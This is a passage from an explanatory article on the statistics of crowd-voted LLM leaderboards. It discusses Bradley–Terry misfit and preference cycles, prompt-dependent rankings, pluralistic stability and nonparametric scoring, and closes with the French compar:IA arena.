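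Searching all of Arena for cycles takes more votes per pair than testing one cycle chosen in advance. The 427 models of November 2026 form 12.9 million sets of three. If every pair had the average of 102 votes, a cycle in which each model beats the next 60% of the time would be 3.5 standard errors from the product rule. But about 5,000 sets would be at least that far from it by chance, even if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly. To stand out among 12.9 million sets, the cycle would need about 280 votes on each pair. A 52% cycle needs 832 votes per pair just to reach two standard errors, even when it is chosen in advance.

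Testing the whole table at once is much more sensitive than looking for single cycles. An analyst can compare each pair's actual win share with the fitted one, divide the difference by its standard error, square it and add up the results. With 9.2 million evenly spread votes, this total would reveal a typical misfit of only half a percentage point per pair. Real preferences almost certainly depart from the Bradley–Terry formula by that much, so the test would probably reject it on Arena. The size of the misfit matters more than whether the test rejects the formula, because half a percentage point corresponds to only 3 or 4 Elo points.

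When Ameli and colleagues gave each pair of models its own threshold for ties, the fit to Arena's wins and losses also improved greatly, so some of the misfit is unrelated to cycles.

### How consistent groups produce a cycle

Pooling can create a cycle even if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly for every kind of prompt. In this example, 60% of prompts are of one kind and 40% of another:

| Result | On 60% of prompts | On 40% of prompts | On all prompts |
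| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 90% | 0.3% | 54% |
| B beats C | 25% | 95% | 53% |
| C beats A | 25% | 95% | 53% |

The models rank A, C, B on the first kind of prompt and B, C, A on the second. The odds around the triangle multiply to 1 in both columns, so one score per model fits each column perfectly. But in the pooled votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

This happens because a vote does not record the size of a difference. On the second kind of prompt, B's lead over A is twice its lead over C, but B already wins 95% of its battles against C, so the larger lead can add fewer than five percentage points. The columns could also describe two groups of voters. If the groups were the same size, a cycle would be impossible, because the model with the higher total score across both would always win the pooled vote. With three groups, a cycle is possible even if they are the same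 size.

A single voter can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose she picks the more accurate answer when she notices a difference in accuracy, and otherwise picks the shorter one. Model A is slightly more accurate than B, and B is slightly more accurate than C, but A's answers are the longest and C's the shortest. She misses the small differences in accuracy, so she prefers B to A and C to B. But she notices the larger difference between A and C, so she prefers A to C.

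To separate these cases, an analyst can first collect fresh votes on the same three pairs, which will make most chance cycles disappear. If a cycle persists, the analyst can split the votes by kind of prompt and by voter. A cycle that comes from pooling should vanish within the groups, while one like the careless reader's should remain. Arena stores the prompts, so it can split votes by kind of prompt. Splitting by voter is much harder when the average visitor votes fewer than three times.

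### A leaderboard for every prompt

If model strengths depend on the prompt, the scores can too. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, trained language models to read a prompt and output a score for each of 130 models. For a prompt $z$, the predicted chance that A beats B is

$$p_{AB}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A(z)-\theta_B(z))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores that vary by prompt. The researchers took small open models of 135 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the part that chooses the next word with one that outputs the scores, and trained the modified models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes.

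They then predicted 41,507 votes not used in training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes better than assigning every outcome an equal chance, and the best prompt-specific model's improvement over the leaderboard was several times larger than that. The visitor's prompt therefore helps predict the vote more than the two models' average strengths do.

This is strong evidence that one set of scores does not fit every prompt, but it doesn't test whether Bradley–Terry fits the pooled votes. Suppose A wins 80% of its battles against B on half the prompts and 20% on the other half. Each model wins half the battles overall, so equal scores fit the pooled votes. But someone who knows which half a prompt belongs to can predict 80% of the votes, compared with 50% for someone who knows only the leaderboard.

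Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to whichever of 34 models has the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered four versions of the router in Arena as ordinary models. All four beat the best single model in the pool, which had 1,364 points. The top version reached 1,389, a lead that corresponds to a win probability of 53.6%. The lead grew to 51 points when each was scored on its own weakest category.

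Some of the 25 points are probably due to luck. The four routers shared 8,616 votes, so each score had a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the best of four equally good routers would score about 8 points too high on average. The winner was also one of the smaller versions, which Frick and colleagues attributed to chance.

One version of the method uses the "both are bad" votes that Arena's main leaderboard counts as ties. It compares both models with an imaginary bad model whose score is fixed at zero:

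$$P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta_A(z)}+e^{\theta_B(z)}}.$$

Visitors are expected to reject both answers a third of the time when both models score 0 on a prompt, and 6% of the time when both score 2. Unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, these scores therefore have a natural zero and give some indication of whether an answer will be good enough to use.

### Fewer votes for each answer

Rankings for narrow subjects have fewer votes to draw on. According to Frick and colleagues, requests about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. A separate SQL ranking would therefore need 500,000 to 830,000 votes across all subjects. With the votes Arena already has, margins of error for SQL would be 13 times as wide as on the full leaderboard, so a margin of 5 points overall would become 65 points on SQL.

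Prompt-to-Leaderboard avoids this problem by learning from similar prompts. To rank models for a whole category, it averages the predicted win probabilities over a sample of prompts and fits one set of scores to the averages. For Chinese-language and mathematics prompts, a sample of 100 to 250 was enough for nearly the best achievable match with the category's own ranking. Those prompts needed no new votes, but the predictions depended on the 1.5 million votes used in training. The method outputs a single number for each model on each prompt, without a margin of error.

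Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, added margins of error with a simpler formula. It gives each model a basic score and adjusts it for every tag that applies to the prompt, such as "code" or "creativity". With ten models and ten tags, the fit has 99 free numbers instead of the 9 needed without tags. They then tested the gaps between scores for a given set of tags and turned the results into possible ranks, as Mogstad and colleagues did for countries and neighbourhoods.

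The votes came from a public Arena dataset of about 140,000 comparisons. The table shows the estimated ranks of two of the ten models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Tags on the prompt | Grok-4 | Qwen-Max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code only | 5 (3 to 8) | 1 (1 to 4) |
| Problem solving only | 9 (6 to 10) | 2 (1 to 8) |
| Creativity only | 1 (1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 9) |
| Specificity only | 1 (1 to 1) | 10 (6 to 10) |
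| Six tags typical of complex coding | 10 (10 to 10) | 2 (1 to 3) |
| Four tags typical of creative tasks | 1 (1 to 1) | 9 (4 to 10) |

Of the ten models, Grok-4 ranks last for complex coding and first for creative tasks. The uncertainty interval for each rank contains no other rank, so no single ranking could describe both kinds of prompt. Rankings for other kinds of prompt are much less certain. For prompts tagged only as problem solving, eight of the ten models could be first.

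The narrow intervals depend on the assumption that the effects of tags add up. Grok-4's last place in complex coding is based on the sum of a basic score and six adjustments. If "code" and "complexity" together affect a model differently than the sum of their separate adjustments, the interval leaves out that error. The researchers also treated the turns of a conversation as independent votes, which probably makes the intervals too narrow. Each interval has its own 5% error rate, so on average up to five of the 100 intervals for single tags could be wrong.

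In a second analysis, Avelar Menendez and colleagues let the scores of five older models change with the length of the prompt. For prompts of 14 to 87 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-4's November 2023 version was clearly first and its June version clearly second. For prompts of 1,127 tokens or more, any of the five could hold any rank. The models may still differ greatly on long prompts, but the intervals widen there because the method draws a straight line through the scores, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the scores for long prompts.

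### Borrowing votes from related tasks

A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too, so votes on one task carry information about the other. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) used this in *Low Rank for Rank* to rank 30 models on ten kinds of task. They assumed that a few underlying abilities, each more important for some tasks than others, explain the whole table of scores. With three abilities, the table has 108 free numbers instead of 290.

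They used 81,150 Arena votes, or about 540 battles per model for each task. By the coin formula, fitting each task separately would give margins of about 29 points, versus 9 for one ranking of all tasks. To see how much sharing helps, the researchers fitted both methods to random subsets of the votes and measured how well they recovered each task's top five, with an error of 0 meaning a perfect match.

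| Share of votes used | Number of votes | Error with sharing | Error with separate fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1,623 | 0.577 | 0.654 |
| 10% | 8,115 | 0.364 | 0.427 |
| 20% | 16,230 | 0.294 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 40,575 | 0.221 | 0.198 |

Sharing helped when votes were scarce, but separate fits were slightly better with half the data. This reversal is partly due to the test's design, because the "true" top fives came from separate fits to all the votes, and separate fits were bound to approach them as the subset grew. If the results could be compared with the real scores, which are unknown, sharing might stay ahead up to a larger subset.

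The same method gives rank intervals. With 20% of the votes, it certified Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a top-ten model for mathematics in 22% of trials, while separate fits never did. With all the votes, both methods always certified it, though the separate fits gave a slightly narrower interval.

The assumption can also cause errors. If a model is unusually good at one task in a way that three shared abilities cannot describe, the fit will pull its score on that task towards the score predicted from its other results. More votes on other tasks would not correct the error.

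### The case against an average voter

Rankings by task still average over the people who ask for the same thing. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that a Bradley–Terry ranking describes a generic voter who may not exist. In their main example, 60% of people rank six models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each model beats those later in the alphabet 60% of the time, so the leaderboard lists them from A to F. Visitors who try the top three will be happy if they belong to the majority, but those in the minority will find only their three least favourite models.

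The researchers then describe a second population with ten different opinions and exactly the same win probabilities. Everyone's favourite in this population is A, B or C, so the same top three suits everybody. No ranking method that uses only the overall win rates can tell the two populations apart, because that takes several votes from each person.

Their remedy comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups can make decisions fairly. A top group of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model outside it,

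$$\text{share of people who prefer that model to all } k\ \le\ \frac1k.$$

In the first population, 40% of people prefer F to all of A, B and C. This is more than a third, so the top three is unstable. In the second population, the share is zero.

To find a stable group, the algorithm samples people and asks each for a series of comparisons. It picks a small set of models that satisfies many of these people, sets those people aside, and picks a smaller set for the rest. It repeats this until the group is full. To produce a ranking, the researchers combine groups of increasing size. They also tried a simpler version that adds one model at a time.

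They proved that, for a group of $k$ models, at most about $16/k$ of people prefer any one outside model to every model in the group. For a group of 16 or fewer, this limit is 100% or more, so it guarantees nothing about a top ten. For a full ranking, the limit rises to about $64/k$. The practical case for the method therefore depends on the simulations, in which it did far better than the proven limits.

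One simulation used Arena data on 20 leading models. The researchers calculated a ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated groups of voters whose preferences were noisy copies of these rankings. The Bradley–Terry ranking was unstable for the top four and top five when opinions within each group were similar, and for the top five when they varied more. Both new rankings were stable throughout. However, each simulated voter's preferences were based on a single category, while a real visitor may ask about cooking one day and code the next.

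The violation was also milder than it sounds. In the two largest categories, with 30% of the simulated voters, the favourite was a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked sixth under Bradley–Terry. Since 30% is more than a quarter or a fifth, the top four and top five were unstable. But the second choice was the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first, in one category and ChatGPT-4o, which ranked second, in the other. Local stability does not measure how much more voters like their favourite than their second choice.

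The method would also need an arena where each person votes many times. One run of the ranking algorithm used 39,080 simulated people, half of whom answered at least 24 comparisons. Arena's visitors averaged 2.7 votes each in early 2024. Haghtalab and colleagues also assume that each person's preferences stay the same across prompts.

A stable ranking changes what a high position means. In the first population, a stable top three could include F, which loses to each of the other models 60% of the time. That top three would help people who want to try a few different models, but A would still be the best choice for someone looking for the model most likely to please a stranger.

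### What an average score still measures

A score can be a useful average even when it fits nobody exactly, just as a country's average income is well defined although few people earn that amount. Even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, the fit still estimates definite quantities, namely the scores it would reach with unlimited votes from a stated population.

If every pair counts equally, these scores rank the models by their average win probability against all the others, because the fit matches each model's total wins. This holds even when preferences form a cycle, although the scores' predictions are then wrong for some pairs.

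In the earlier example with two kinds of prompt, A ranks first with an average win probability of 50.6%, followed by C at 50% and B at 49.4%. But C beats A in 53% of their direct battles, so C would move into first place if the site removed B and its votes. A model's average score therefore depends on which other models are on the list, as well as on the prompts and voters.

### Choosing the target before the model

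Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, propose to define the score first and then estimate it without assuming that Bradley–Terry holds. Let $\mu(X)$ be the table of win probabilities for a prompt $X$, and let $F$ be a rule that turns such a table into scores. The target is the average over all prompts,

$$\theta=\mathbb E\big[F(\mu(X))\big].$$

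One choice of $F$ makes a model's score its average win probability, also called its Borda score. Another gives the random-walk scores of the Markov chain method that Daynauth and colleagues tested. A third gives the Bradley–Terry scores closest to the table's log-odds.

A machine-learning model first predicts the win probabilities for each prompt. Its mistakes would bias the scores, so the method uses the real votes to correct them:

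$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[F(\hat\mu(x_i))+\sum_{j\ne k}\frac{s_{i,jk}}{\pi_{jk}(x_i)}\,J_{jk}\,\big(y_{i,jk}-\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket is the difference between a vote $y$ and its prediction. The indicator $s$ is 1 if people voted on that pair and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability that they would vote on it. $J$ measures how strongly the score depends on that pair's win probability. A model trained on other votes predicts each vote, so it can't simply repeat an answer it memorized.

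In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, 95% intervals based on the uncorrected predictions contained the true scores in 5% to 20% of runs. Corrected intervals contained them in 85% to 97% of runs, with the Bradley–Terry version having the lowest rate, between 85% and 90%. A method that assumed preferences follow Bradley–Terry was more precise when the simulated preferences did so exactly, but it did worse when they did not.

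The researchers also applied their method to votes on 20 early Arena models. The rankings were broadly similar, but the Bradley–Terry version differed more from an earlier published ranking than the other two did. One possible reason is that this version averages log-odds over prompts, while an ordinary leaderboard effectively averages wins.

This choice can reverse the order of two models. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time on 30% of prompts and 25% of the time on the rest. A wins 47% of all battles, so an ordinary fit puts it 19 points behind. Averaging the log-odds across prompts puts A 106 points ahead, because log-odds rise steeply as a win probability approaches 100%. Both calculations are correct, and a site has to choose the one that fits what its readers want to know.

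### What "preferred by Arena users" means

In psychology, test designers must collect evidence for each conclusion that people will draw from a test's results. A test that works for research may be unsuitable for clinical decisions, so calling a test valid makes little sense without naming a use. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) applies this principle to leaderboards built from benchmark scores.

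By this standard, an Arena score is good evidence that the site's visitors tend to prefer the answers a model gives to their prompts. A claim that the model is more accurate, or better for a law firm, needs more evidence. It also requires ruling out other explanations for the votes, such as a preference for longer answers, whose effect Arena's style control only partly removes.

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd agreed with experts on 72% to 83% of battles, and experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. But one model won most of the battles in each comparison, so chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly three quarters of them. The leading models of late 2026 are much closer together, so the 2024 figures are weak evidence about whether a crowd can recognize the better of two excellent answers.

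The 2025 router gives newer evidence that votes contain information about which models are right on which kinds of question. Frick and colleagues tested it on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions whose answers a computer can check. For each question, the router chose a model using only what it had learned from Arena votes. It scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose from. This doesn't show that a visitor can spot the error in a particular answer.

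Many visitors also leave without voting. Frauen and colleagues' method requires that, for a given prompt, whether a visitor votes is unrelated to which answer they prefer. Suppose models A and B each give the better answer half the time, but visitors vote in 60% of the battles they think A won and 40% of those they think B won. A will then win 60% of the recorded votes, which gives it a lead of 70 points, and collecting more votes will not reduce that lead.

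### A second population: France's compar:IA

The French government opened its own arena, compar:IA, to the public in October 2024, mainly to collect French-language data and to teach people about AI. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and 89% of the data was in French, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*. Visitors don't need an account, and after they vote, they see the models' names and an estimate of the energy used.

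The site has published a Bradley–Terry leaderboard since November 2025. 250,000 votes across 104 models would give each model about 4,800 battles on average, enough for a margin of roughly 10 points if every vote were independent. However, the leaderboard also counts reactions to individual messages, so one conversation can supply several related judgments.

The site's visitors and prompts are unusual. Science and technology account for 18% of the topics and education for 14%, probably because many schools and universities use the site. In 2026, the operators expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through a national digital-skills programme. The site may publish any prompt, which gives people a reason not to enter confidential work. Termignon and colleagues warn that the ranking may not reflect how well models perform in professional use.

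A model that ranks higher on compar:IA than on Arena might write better French, or it might suit students and the questions they ask. Rankings also depend on how a site runs each model. Early on, compar:IA ran open models without a system prompt, the standing instructions that many commercial models receive by default, and this lack may have put the open models at a disadvantage.

Comparing French and English prompts on the same site would remove some of these differences. But compar:IA collects no information about its visitors' age, education or occupation, so nobody can reweight its votes to represent the French population or check whether students and professionals prefer different models.
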